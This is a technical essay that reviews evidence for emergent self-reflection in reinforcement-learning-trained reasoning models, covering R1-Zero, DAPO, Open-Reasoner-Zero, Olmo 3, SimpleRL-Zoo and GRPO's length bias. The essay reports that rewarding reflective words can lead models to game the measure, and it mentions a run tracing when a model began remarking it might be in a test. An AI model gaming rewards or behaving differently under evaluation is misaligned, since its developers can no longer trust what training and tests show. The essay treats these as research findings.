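DeepSeek used the phrase "aha moment" for different things in its two accounts. In January 2025, the phrase referred to a response in which an intermediate version of the model, while solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. In *Nature*, Guo and colleagues printed the same response but described the aha moment as a sudden increase in the use of "wait". A few weeks after the January account, Mercer and colleagues described self-reflection as an emergent property and a key finding that needed further research.

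The printed response shows that the model could interrupt itself by that point in training, and the word count is evidence of how common "wait" became. DeepSeek doesn't say which training step the response came from, so it can't be used to date the increase. It is also unclear from the count whether later uses of "wait" resembled the one in the response.

It is also unclear whether the famous interruption helped. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of this equation, where a is greater than 1:

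√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The model squares both sides twice and gets:

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0

This is correct. The model then interrupts itself, goes back to the original equation and begins squaring both sides again. The printed excerpt ends there, before the model has found a mistake or tried another method.

A check would have been useful a little later. The fourth-degree equation can be factored as:

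(x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0

The squared equation has four real solutions, but squaring introduced three of them, and only x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2 satisfies the original equation. With a = 3, the only valid solution is x = 1. A model that added all four solutions would wrongly get zero. Checking them in the original equation could have corrected such an error, but the excerpt ends too early to show whether R1-Zero did so.

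#### What can be dated

The model occasionally used "wait" between steps 4,000 and 7,000, at least 1,200 steps before DeepSeek raised the cap. The higher cap therefore can't explain how the model came to use the word, though it may explain much of the later spike.

Most of the improvement in mathematics also came before the spike. By the end of the January curves, R1-Zero had made about nine tenths of its eventual gain on AIME, and "wait" had been rare for most of the run up to that point. Frequent use of "wait" therefore can't have caused most of the gain. Guo and colleagues write that reflection and the exploration of alternatives substantially boosted the model's performance, which could still be true because the other reflective words had been rising since early in training.

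A direct test would give two checkpoints, one from just before step 8,200 and one from a few hundred steps later, the same limit of 65,536 tokens and compare how often they write "wait". If the earlier checkpoint used the word as often as the later one, the spike came from the additional room, and if it used the word less, the model learned the habit after the change. DeepSeek has released the finished R1-Zero, so outsiders can measure how much the final model's use of "wait" depends on the length limit, but its list of released models doesn't include the earlier checkpoints.

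## Open reproductions at 7 and 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek has not released R1-Zero's earlier checkpoints, but by March 2025 other groups had run zero RL on smaller models and published their code and data. Three of these runs started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model, which DeepSeek had also used for a smaller zero-RL run that reached 47% on AIME 2024. Because the starting model is the same, differences between the curves come from the training recipe, chance, or how each group tested its model.

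### Open-Reasoner-Zero and its "step moment"

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes, mainly those with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO that trains a value function alongside the model. At their settings, each token's advantage is (before normalisation):

advantage = final reward − value function's estimate just before the token

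Moonshot AI avoided value functions for k1.5 because an accurate one would penalise a flawed step immediately, but that doesn't happen with these settings. Suppose the value estimate is 0.7 before a mistake and 0.2 after it, and the model then writes "wait", recovers and gets the right answer. The mistake gets an advantage of 0.3 and the "wait" gets 0.8, whereas GRPO would give both the same advantage. This recipe might therefore make recoveries become common earlier in training than GRPO would, although Hu and colleagues didn't test that.

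In each training step, the model writes 64 responses to each of 128 problems, and a single update uses all 8,192 responses. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. The checker only reads text inside answer tags, so part of the early rise in reward comes from the model learning the format.

The 32-billion-parameter model trained for 1,100 steps on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, then for 100 more steps on about 13,000 problems, each of which it had solved in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts. It finished at 48.1% on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. Chance alone gives that score a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it is not clearly higher than DeepSeek's 47%.

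Hu and colleagues call a sudden rise in reward and response length a "step moment". They report one around step 680, when training reward, mean response length, and the mean length of correct reflective responses all begin to rise faster.

A response counts as reflective if it contains any of five strings: "wait,", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively," and "however,". The number of matches doesn't matter. The third curve is the average length of the reflective responses that reached the right answer.

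This average stays above the mean length of all responses throughout training. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses extra thinking time to reach correct answers. But longer responses are also more likely to contain one of the strings by chance. Suppose that half of all responses have 500 tokens, half have 4,000, and the strings occur at random about once per 1,000 tokens. About 39% of the short responses and 98% of the long ones would contain a string. Responses with a string would average about 3,000 tokens, compared with 2,250 for all responses, even if the strings had no effect.

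The two length curves are also not independent evidence, because if all responses get longer at step 680, the correct reflective ones do too. The share of responses that are reflective would be more informative, but it isn't one of the three curves. Hu and colleagues read responses from before and after step 680 and found the reflection "more pronounced" afterwards, but they don't say how many they read or how often they saw it.

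#### Which model, and did a setting change?

The plots that show sudden rises in benchmark scores are for the 7-billion-parameter model. The plot that shows step 680 isn't labelled with a model size, but it is probably for the same model, because Hu and colleagues discuss step moments in detail only for that one. If so, the model was still weak after its step moment. It finished training with a score of 17.9% on AIME 2024, or about 5 problems out of 30.

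Hu and colleagues report no change of settings at step 680. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, and the only mid-run change they describe is the larger model's switch to hard problems after step 1,100. The model wasn't starting a new pass through the data either, since one pass through 129,000 problems takes about 1,008 steps at 128 problems per step. With the 57,000-problem version of the dataset that the paper also mentions, new passes would begin near steps 446 and 891.

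The step moment is therefore better evidence of a change in the model than R1-Zero's spike in "wait", which occurred close to when the length cap changed. It is still one event in one run, but Hu and colleagues released their code, settings, data and trained weights, so others can repeat the run to see whether the jump recurs. Their list of released resources doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints, which would let anyone compare the model just before and just after step 680.

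### Five changes that took DAPO from 30% to 50%

*DAPO* reports zero RL on Qwen2.5-32B with 17,000 mathematics problems. The researchers adapted the problems to have integer answers, which are easier to check automatically. For example, they changed a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 so that its answer is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from near 0% to 50%, in half as many updates as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run.

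The same team reached only 30% with plain GRPO, although DeepSeek had also used GRPO. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's report left out important details. They added five changes, one at a time.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | – |
| + ignore responses that hit the length cap | 36% | 6 |
| + let rare tokens become common faster | 38% | 2 |
| + penalise very long responses gradually | 41% | 3 |
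| + give every token equal weight | 42% | 1 |
| + replace problems with all-right or all-wrong responses | 50% | 8 |

Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance variation between attempts. The gains of 6 and 8 points are too large to be explained by this variation, but the gains of 1 and 2 points could be. Results also vary between training runs, and each change might have produced a different gain if the changes had been added in a different order.

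By default, a response cut off at the length cap counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound, so the model learns to avoid long responses. Leaving these responses out of the update removes that penalty and should let length grow more freely. *DAPO* reports that this also made training much more stable.

GRPO limits how much a token's probability can rise in one round of training, usually to about 1.2 times its previous value, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can reach 100%. The researchers raised the limit to 1.28 times to let rare tokens become common faster. If the limit held exactly, a "wait" with a probability of 1% would need at least 22 rounds to reach 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one. This setting can therefore affect how soon a rare habit becomes common. The researchers report that the change kept entropy from collapsing, but they don't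 describe a separate effect on length.

The gradual penalty on very long responses, described in the first section, starts at 16,384 tokens. It lowers the reward for responses that approach the cap, so it should flatten the length curve there.

**Giving every token equal weight.** Plain GRPO gives every response the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. It therefore penalises long stretches of gibberish or repetition only weakly, and in the team's runs response length and entropy grew too much. With equal token weights, length grew more steadily. Accuracy rose by only one point, so the length curve can change noticeably with little change in accuracy.

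**Replacing uninformative problems.** As the model improves, it answers more problems correctly in every response. In *DAPO*, the researchers replace these problems, and those with only wrong responses, until the batch is full. The model then reaches the same accuracy in fewer steps, although each step requires more generation. *DAPO* doesn't isolate the effect on response length. If the length plot covers only the remaining problems, the average would be higher because many easy problems with short answers are left out.

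Even with all five changes, length sometimes stagnated or fell for long periods. The researchers also found that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems. This is a reason for caution about the reward curve at Open-Reasoner-Zero's step moment, although the 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark scores also rose suddenly.

*DAPO* reports that checking and reflection were virtually absent early in training and appeared later. In one example, the model calculates that 54.75 residents of a town own all four items in a problem, notices that the number must be whole, and switches to another method. The excerpt ends before the final answer, but the new method leads to the correct one, 73. This check exposed a real mistake, unlike the interruption in DeepSeek's "aha moment". The paper doesn't give the training step for this example or count how often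 such checks occurred.

### STILL-3-Zero-32B and reflective words at step 0

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, also applied RL to Qwen2.5-32B, but they report signs of reflection before training began. They tracked three groups of keywords in the responses of their model, STILL-3-Zero-32B, to AIME problems:

- verification, such as "verify" and "confirm";
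- reflection, such as "however" and "wait";
- correction, such as "correct" and "revise".

The keyword ratio was about 0.1 at step 0 and rose during training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the base model already showed these behaviours and that RL strengthened them.

They don't define the ratio precisely. It is too high to be a share of all words, so it may be the share of responses that contain a keyword. The model's starting score on AIME was 2.08%, which is only possible with at least 8 attempts at each of the 30 problems, or 240 responses. If the ratio is a share of those responses, at least 24 of them contained a keyword.

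This doesn't necessarily contradict the *DAPO* researchers' impression that reflection was virtually absent. A response can contain "however" or "the correct formula" without any reflection. The model may also have produced some of the keywords at step 0 because the prompt suggested them. On smaller models, Chen and colleagues tested a short prompt similar to DeepSeek's and a long one that told the model to verify its steps and suggested phrases such as "Wait" and "double check". They recommend the long prompt in general, but they don't specify which one they used when describing the 32-billion-parameter run.

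The run used 90,000 problems. Each step sampled 16 responses to each of 128 problems and made one update. Responses averaged about 500 tokens at the start and grew as AIME accuracy rose to 37.08%, with no sign of levelling off. Chen and colleagues first limited the context to 8,000 tokens, because the base model sometimes wrote long stretches of gibberish, and gradually raised the limit to 20,000. Some of the later growth in length could therefore come from the higher limit, although they found that the lower limit didn't restrict early growth.

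One of their examples asks for the smallest positive a for which all roots of x³ + ax² + ax + 1 = 0 are real. The base model wrongly states that −1 is not a root and never reaches an answer. After RL, the model finds a = 3, writes "Let's double-check", and gives the same answer. The answer was already correct before the check, which is the usual pattern in *First Try Matters*.

#### The same base model with different length curves

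Chen and colleagues also varied one setting at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. Response length grew quickly when they updated the model only on responses from its current version, but growth stalled when they reused responses from slightly older versions. Sampling 64 responses per problem instead of 8 made responses longer, as did a higher temperature. The long prompt produced shorter responses than the short prompt, with similar test accuracy.

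Hu and colleagues also found that response length grew more in their models when they removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and when they trained on 57,000 problems instead of 7,500. A milestone such as "responses passed 2,000 tokens at step 300" therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the base model.

Developers can also raise these measures directly. In experiments on models that already had a cold start, Chen and colleagues added a reward for words such as "wait", "but" and "verify", up to 20 per response. Responses gradually got longer, but the researchers concluded that such rewards can encourage a model to game the measure without improving its reasoning.

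### Olmo 3: a run with released checkpoints

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is probably the best-documented open run since then. The release includes the training data, code and checkpoints for every stage, starting with pre-training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Its RL algorithm is a version of GRPO with several changes from *DAPO*, including equal token weights and a higher limit on probability increases.

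Ai2 trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Think models with a cold start, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally with RL on about 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat. In the 7-billion-parameter RL run, response length dipped slightly before rising slowly. Ettinger and colleagues think this is because the earlier stages had already taught the model to write very long responses. Ai2 later continued the 32-billion-parameter run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, which is more than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The resulting model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024.

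The RL-Zero models come from applying RL directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, with separate runs for mathematics, programming, instruction following, general chat and a mixture. The mathematics run used 13,314 problems and lasted 2,000 steps. Its AIME scores rose sharply in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that.

The researchers repeated the training with random rewards to check that the model wasn't just recalling leaked test answers. Scores stayed flat or fell, so the gains in the original run probably depended on rewarding correct answers.

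Even this base model had seen examples of long reasoning, which Ai2 deliberately included in midtraining, a late stage of pre-training on selected data. Ai2 compared two early versions of the base model with different midtraining data. During RL, responses got longer in one but not in the other, which had seen too little reasoning data. So the length curve can depend on the base model as well as the RL recipe.

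Ettinger and colleagues infer from the flat length curve that the second model wasn't backtracking or verifying its answers. That may be true, but the curve would also stay flat if the model added short checks and shortened the rest of its response by the same amount. Counting how often the model backtracked or checked its answers would show whether the inference is correct.

The Olmo researchers also released a revised mathematics run, Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero. They raised the length cap from about 12,000 tokens to 16,000 and stopped ignoring cut-off responses, although ignoring them had added 6 points in *DAPO*. The revised run improved more slowly at first but later overtook the original and levelled off at about 50% on AIME. The researchers found that ignoring cut-off responses had made responses longer on average and training less stable. The benefit of ignoring them seems to depend on the rest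 of the training setup.

### Comparing step counts

The table shows how much data each run used per step, where a step is one update. The totals include only responses used for training.

| Run | Responses per round | Updates per round | Responses per update | Updates | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 8,192 | 16 | 512 | 10,400 | 5.3 million |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 8,192 | 1 | 8,192 | 1,200 | 9.8 million |
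| *DAPO* | 8,192 | 16 | 512 | half of DeepSeek's 32B run | – |
| STILL-3-Zero-32B | 2,048 | 1 | 2,048 | – | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 512 | 1 | 512 | 1,400 | 0.72 million |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 750 | 0.77 million |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero 7B (mathematics) | 256 | 1 | 256 | 2,000 | 0.51 million |

Hu and colleagues report that Open-Reasoner-Zero outperformed DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run in a tenth of the steps, and *DAPO* reports outperforming it in half the steps. By those figures, Open-Reasoner-Zero took a fifth as many steps as *DAPO*, but each step used 16 times as many responses, so it learned from about 3.2 times as many in total. If DeepSeek used 512 responses per update, as it did for R1-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero also learned from about 1.6 times as many responses as DeepSeek's run.

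The *DAPO* total excludes discarded responses. According to Ettinger and colleagues, DAPO's sampling method generates responses to three times as many prompts as each batch needs. If that is right, the two runs generated similar numbers of responses.

The number of responses used per training step also affects how sudden an improvement looks. The first 200 steps of Olmo's RL-Zero mathematics run used about 51,000 responses. Open-Reasoner-Zero used that many in just over six steps, so an improvement over the same number of responses would look almost vertical on its plot.

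Differences in response length make training steps even less comparable between runs. In its first step, STILL-3-Zero-32B generated 2,048 responses of about 500 tokens each, or about 1 million tokens. Ettinger and colleagues give a mean response length of 14,628 tokens for Olmo 3. At that length, a step of 512 responses contains about 7.5 million tokens.

### What outsiders can measure with the weights

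Ai2's *olmo 3 post training* page lists intermediate checkpoints for the RL-Zero models in each domain, and Ai2's *OLMo 3 7B Think* model card explains that the checkpoints are labelled by step number. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model, however, Ai2 released only the last few RL checkpoints because of a technical problem.

With these weights, an outsider can give every checkpoint the same problems, with the same prompt and length limit, and measure the share of responses that contain a real check. They can also generate as many responses as they need. If 10,000 responses from step 0 contain no checks, the true rate is probably below 0.03%, whereas a batch of 512 with no checks would only show that it is probably below 0.6%.

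Some changes can be measured before they show up in responses. A researcher could give each checkpoint the same half-finished solution with a planted mistake and measure the probability that the next word is "wait". If this rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 between two checkpoints, 512 continuations sampled from each would probably include none that start with "wait", but the hundredfold increase would be obvious from the probabilities.

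Researchers can also use the weights to test whether checking improves accuracy. They could stop a checkpoint from writing the words that usually begin a check and measure how much accuracy falls, although the model might switch to other words. Running an early and a late checkpoint with the same token limit would help show how much of the improvement came from longer responses, which can't be determined from the slope in the Kimi k1.5 report.

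Outsiders can also continue or repeat the training. AIML-TUDA made *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* by training Ai2's model for one more pass through the RL data with the same recipe. It reports that instruction following and safety improved, while reasoning stayed about the same. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a different random seed could test whether a jump like the one at step 680 recurs at the same point.

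A change in behaviour can only be dated to the interval between two saved checkpoints, but rerunning the training and saving more often can narrow that interval. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, from cbai-eval-awareness, repeats the first 100 steps of the 32-billion-parameter Think model's supervised training, with a checkpoint every 25 steps, to trace when the model began to mention that it might be in a test. The run covers the cold start, where a habit may appear before the RL curve begins.

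## Two studies that measure length and behaviour separately

The Olmo 3 researchers inferred from a flat length curve that one of their models wasn't checking its work. Two papers from March 2025 measure response length and reasoning behaviour separately, and their results give reasons to be careful with that kind of inference. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tracks both during RL on ten base models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* looks for reflection in base models before any RL, and argues that a common training formula can lengthen responses by itself.

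### Ten base models under one recipe

*SimpleRL-Zoo* applied zero RL to Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with easier sets for weaker models, and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Each iteration used 8 responses to each of 1,024 problems, so a model went through its training set about once every eight iterations.

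The researchers tested the models regularly and added two measures to the usual mean length. The clip ratio is the share of responses that hit the length limit before finishing. The average stopped length is the mean length of the responses that ended on their own. If 95% of responses end after 600 tokens and the other 5% repeat themselves until they reach a limit of 16,000, the average stopped length is 600 tokens, but the ordinary mean is 1,370.

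Stopped length can also be misleading, because it rises when a model learns to finish long responses that used to hit the limit. Those responses now count towards the average, even though the model may be reasoning as before. A rise in stopped length is most convincing when the clip ratio was low all along, and for most of the ten models it was below 5%.

GPT-4o labelled the models' responses to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and enumeration (working through every case). The plots show the share of responses that contain each behaviour, not a total count.

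### Longer responses with and without new behaviours

The table covers eight of the ten models. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Accuracy before and after RL | Response length | Labelled behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | about 300 to over 1,200 tokens | verification and enumeration up 3 to 4 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | grew | verification and enumeration up 3 to 4 times |
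| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | grew | verification and backtracking from near 0% to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | grew | subgoal setting up 4 to 5 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | grew slowly | common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | grew slowly | common from the start, little change |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% → 18.6% | unstable, many cut off | rare throughout |
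| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% → 59.5% | roughly flat | not described |

DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses became about four times as long in 80 iterations. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that the model's performance more than tripled over the same period, although the scores in the paper's table rose only 2.6-fold. The difference might arise because the table's starting scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, while the later scores come from random sampling.

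Mistral-Small-24B is the clearest case of a behaviour becoming more frequent during RL. Almost none of its early responses contained verification or backtracking, but about half did later, so the share crossed any sensible threshold for "common" during training.

The two larger Qwen models in the table gained 15 and 16 points without a comparable change in behaviour. They already checked and backtracked often before training. Chen and colleagues similarly found reflective keywords at step 0 of STILL-3-Zero-32B. A rising length curve from a Qwen2.5 base model is therefore weak evidence that training added a new behaviour. This applies to three of the runs in the previous section, which started from Qwen2.5-32B.

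Mistral-7B-v0.1's responses grew longer because many of them ran on until they hit the length limit, and when the researchers read these, they found incoherent text in several languages. The model's accuracy still rose by 13 points. About two thirds of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where its score rose from 21.2% to 75.0%. On a plot showing only accuracy and mean length, this run would have looked like a smaller version of R1-Zero.

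The researchers also deliberately made responses much longer without improving accuracy. They did this by training Mistral-7B on hard problems it could rarely solve, giving Llama-3.1-8B a reward of −1 for answers in the wrong format, and sampling only 1 or 4 responses per problem when training Mistral-Small-24B.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* doesn't identify a model that picked up new behaviours while its responses stayed about the same length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes closest, since it gained 22 points while its stopped length, the mean length of responses that finished before the limit, stayed nearly constant. Its context holds only about 4,000 tokens, and most of the change in its overall mean length came from the clip ratio, the share of responses cut off at the limit. The paper doesn't report how often this model checked its work, so the gain could have come from better mathematics or from checks that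 replaced other text.

A cold start can also suppress a behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions before RL. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, verification, backtracking and enumeration reached lower peaks during RL than when RL started from the base model. After 500 steps, verification and enumeration declined later in RL. Moonshot AI and Alibaba instead used long chains of thought for their cold starts. The opposite result here suggests that the content of the examples matters more than whether a model gets a cold start.

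### What GPT-4o counted as a check

For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the researchers compared the behaviours GPT-4o labelled with a count of words such as "wait", "recheck" and "however". The words stayed rare and their frequency hardly changed during training, while the labelled behaviours rose substantially. A plot of the word counts alone, the kind DeepSeek made for R1-Zero, would have suggested that the model never learned to reflect.

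The researchers say this is because many checks don't use the listed words. In some of the printed examples, the model writes "let's check" instead. But the examples also raise doubts about the labels.

In one problem, three consecutive multiples of 3 average a, four consecutive multiples of 4 average a + 27, and the smallest and largest of the seven numbers average 42. The trained model correctly finds a = 27, then lists the multiples of 4 as 16, 20, 24 and 28 when they should be 48, 52, 56 and 60. It finds that the smallest and largest numbers don't average 42 and writes "Let's try again". It then averages 24 and 30, gets 27 and stops. *SimpleRL-Zoo* presents this as backtracking that the word list would miss, although "try again" is on the list. The check showed that something was wrong, but the model never found the error and gave the answer it already had.

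In another example, the model calculates a dot product and two vector lengths to find the angle between two lines. The paper calls this implicit verification on the grounds that the model recalculates intermediate results, but in the printed response the model calculates each quantity once, as anyone solving the problem would have to. GPT-4o's instructions told it to "actively identify and emphasize" helpful behaviours, which may have led it to identify them too readily.

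A third example is much better. Mistral-Small-24B needs to find numbers a and b for which f(x) − f(a) = (x − a)²(x − b), where f(x) = x³ + 3x² + 1. It tries b = 0, substitutes the result into a second equation, gets 9/4 where it needs 0, and writes "Let's try another possibility". It ends with a = −2 and b = 1, which is correct. The base model had answered a = −1 and b = −1.

Generous labelling could inflate the measured frequency of a behaviour at every checkpoint, but it is unlikely to produce a rise from almost nothing to half of all responses. Small differences between models are less reliable.

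### Why pass@1 and pass@8 moved apart

*SimpleRL-Zoo* also tracks pass@8, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. For one problem with a chance p of success on each attempt:

pass@8 = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@8 | Gap between pass@8 and pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 7 points |
| 10% | 57.0% | 47 points |
| 25% | 90.0% | 65 points |
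| 50% | 99.6% | 50 points |
| 90% | almost 100% | 10 points |

During RL training, the gap between Mistral-Small-24B's pass@1 and pass@8 widened, exceeding 30 points by iteration 100, averaged over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier competition) and MATH-500. Pass@8 was rising too, and by iteration 100 the model's pass@1 had overtaken the pass@8 it started with. If RL only made a model reliable on problems it could already solve now and then, pass@1 would climb towards a nearly fixed pass@8, closing the gap.

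A wide gap means many problems are in the middle rows of the table. Some must have moved up from the top row or below it, so the model had begun to solve problems it had almost never solved before, which the pass@1 curve alone couldn't have shown.

The researchers conclude that RL did more than reorder answers the model could already produce. On AIME and AMC, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model when both had up to 128 attempts. This is good evidence against simple reordering within 128 attempts, but RL could still have amplified very rare successes. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 1.3% chance of solving it within 128. The plot covers a single model, and the paper doesn't test whether the newly solved problems were the ones on which it backtracked.

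### Reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base

The second paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examines what base models do before reinforcement learning starts. It tests Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting point, on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Each model generated 8 responses per problem at each of 10 temperatures, or 40,000 responses in total.

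They searched for 15 phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it gave too many false positives. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge each response, and combined the two methods to remove each one's mistakes. For example, one model's "increase k and check again" matched a phrase but involved no reflection, because it was only an instruction to try the next number.

Nearly all the base models reflected on some problems, and DeepSeek-V3-Base did so a "decent amount". While counting the entries in the first rows of Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave a correct formula. The behaviour R1-Zero is best known for therefore occurred in its base model before the first RL update, and apparently helped. The base model also wrote "Aha!" in another response, but to introduce a new idea rather than correct an earlier one.

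The main count can make reflection look more common than it is, because a problem counts if at least one of its eight responses contains reflection. If 5% of responses contained reflection and they were spread at random, 34% of problems would count. The measure is useful for finding out whether a behaviour exists, but its results can't be compared directly with the shares of responses in *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

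Model families also use different phrases. The Llama model often wrote "think again", while "re-evaluate" and "verify again" never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses. A fixed word list can therefore make one family look more reflective than another when they differ only in vocabulary.

### Whether R1-Zero's reflection came with better answers

Reflection appeared more often in R1-Zero's responses than in its base model's responses to the same problems, so RL made reflection more common. To test whether reflection was associated with higher accuracy, the researchers picked the problems on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. They sampled 100 new responses to each problem and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

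This result is weaker than it may sound. If R1-Zero gets a problem right every time, the two groups tie, and the problem counts as one where reflection didn't help. With 50 responses in each group and accuracy near 50%, the difference in accuracy between the groups has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

A model may also reflect more when its reasoning is going wrong. Suppose that 50 of the 100 responses start well and all end correctly, 10 of them after some reflection. The other 50 start badly. Of these, 40 reflect and half of those recover, while the remaining 10 don't reflect and stay wrong. The reflective group is then right 60% of the time and the other group 80%, even though reflection corrected 20 answers. The comparison shows that reflective words are a poor sign of a correct answer, but not how the same responses would have turned out without reflection.

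*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also leaves open whether reflection helps during training by making the model explore more, which would resemble the training benefit in *First Try Matters*.

### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

R1-Zero's responses grew throughout training, and many readers took that growth as a sign of deeper reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* offers a second explanation, based on plain GRPO's practice of giving every response the same total weight. Each token receives:

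weight per token = A_i / (number of tokens in response i)

A_i is the response's advantage, positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. The table uses +1 and −1, which are the actual values when half the responses in a group are right.

| Response | Length (tokens) | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −0.0001 |
| Right | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Right | 10,000 | +0.0001 |

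Suppose a response has gone wrong after 1,000 tokens, and the model could either stop or carry on for another 9,000. If it stops, the stopping token gets a penalty of 0.001. If it carries on and is still wrong, the continuing token gets a penalty of only 0.0001. Training discourages both choices, but it discourages stopping ten times as strongly, so the model becomes more likely to carry on. For right answers, the stopping token gets the larger reward, so the model becomes more likely to stop. Dividing every response by the same constant would remove both biases.

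The two pressures cancel if right and wrong responses have the same mix of lengths, because a group's advantages add up to zero and so the total push towards stopping at 1,000 tokens is also zero. But the text so far often shows that the model is stuck, and the model could learn to write long, rambling text in those cases and to be brief when the attempt is going well. This is the pattern the researchers describe.

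#### What happened without the division

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with standard GRPO and with a modified version, Dr. GRPO. Responses lengthened in both runs as reward rose. Under standard GRPO they kept lengthening after reward gains slowed, while under Dr. GRPO they grew much less. Dr. GRPO also produced substantially shorter wrong answers on benchmarks, with similar accuracy. A comparison on a Llama model with extra mathematics pre-training showed the same pattern.

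The early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests that dividing by response length isn't the only reason responses lengthen. The late growth under standard GRPO is more suspicious, because the extra length brought little extra reward. However, Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much the easiest and hardest problems count, so the experiment tests two changes together. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that removing these divisions makes the updates noisier.

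R1-Zero's responses don't clearly show the predicted pattern. On the 500 MATH problems, right answers grew about eightfold, from an average of 621 characters for DeepSeek-V3-Base to 4,965 for R1-Zero, and wrong answers grew by about the same factor, from 1,039 to 8,206. If the division had mainly lengthened wrong answers, they should have grown more than right ones, especially as the problems R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder. But the averages leave out responses that hit the length limit, and rambling could have spread from wrong answers to right ones.

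#### Later objections

*Cliff* (2026), a paper on a related training method, argues that GRPO lengthens responses only when the right ones are already longer than the wrong ones. Its reasoning starts from the sum of the advantages over all the tokens in a group:

length pressure = (number right) × (advantage of a right response) × (mean right length − mean wrong length)

The pressure on response length is the sum of the advantages of all tokens in a group, with each token weighted equally. If longer attempts at a problem succeed more often, this sum is positive and responses grow. The original GRPO divides by response length, which would always make the sum zero. The argument therefore describes the modified versions without that division better than the original, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticises.

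*SimpleRL-Zoo* used equal token weights, so DeepSeek-Math-7B's fourfold growth in response length can't have come from dividing by response length. It probably happened because longer attempts succeeded more often. *Cliff* also claims that a model can't exploit length under this rule, but Mistral-7B's long gibberish shows that useless length can still grow when training becomes unstable.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the original argument but considers the effect in GRPO minor, because the contributions of right and wrong responses roughly balance. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO, though harder problems could also produce that difference. The term may also affect accuracy less than length. When *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought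 Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected version of GRPO to repeat its comparison of training on right and wrong responses, the accuracy trends stayed the same.

### Which training recipes contain the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* both reproduce DeepSeek's published GRPO formula with the division included. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, so the division may have contributed to R1-Zero's length curve, but the training code may have differed from the published formula.

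PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that Open-Reasoner-Zero's code does, as do four other open PPO implementations. Responses at Open-Reasoner-Zero's "step moment" therefore grew longer under the same bias. The division was there from the start, so it can't by itself explain why growth sped up at step 680.

One of the other four implementations was verl, a widely used training library. *SimpleRL-Zoo* also used verl and reports that its default version of GRPO left the division out. Both statements could be true, since the first concerns PPO and the second GRPO, but the library's name alone isn't enough to tell which applies.

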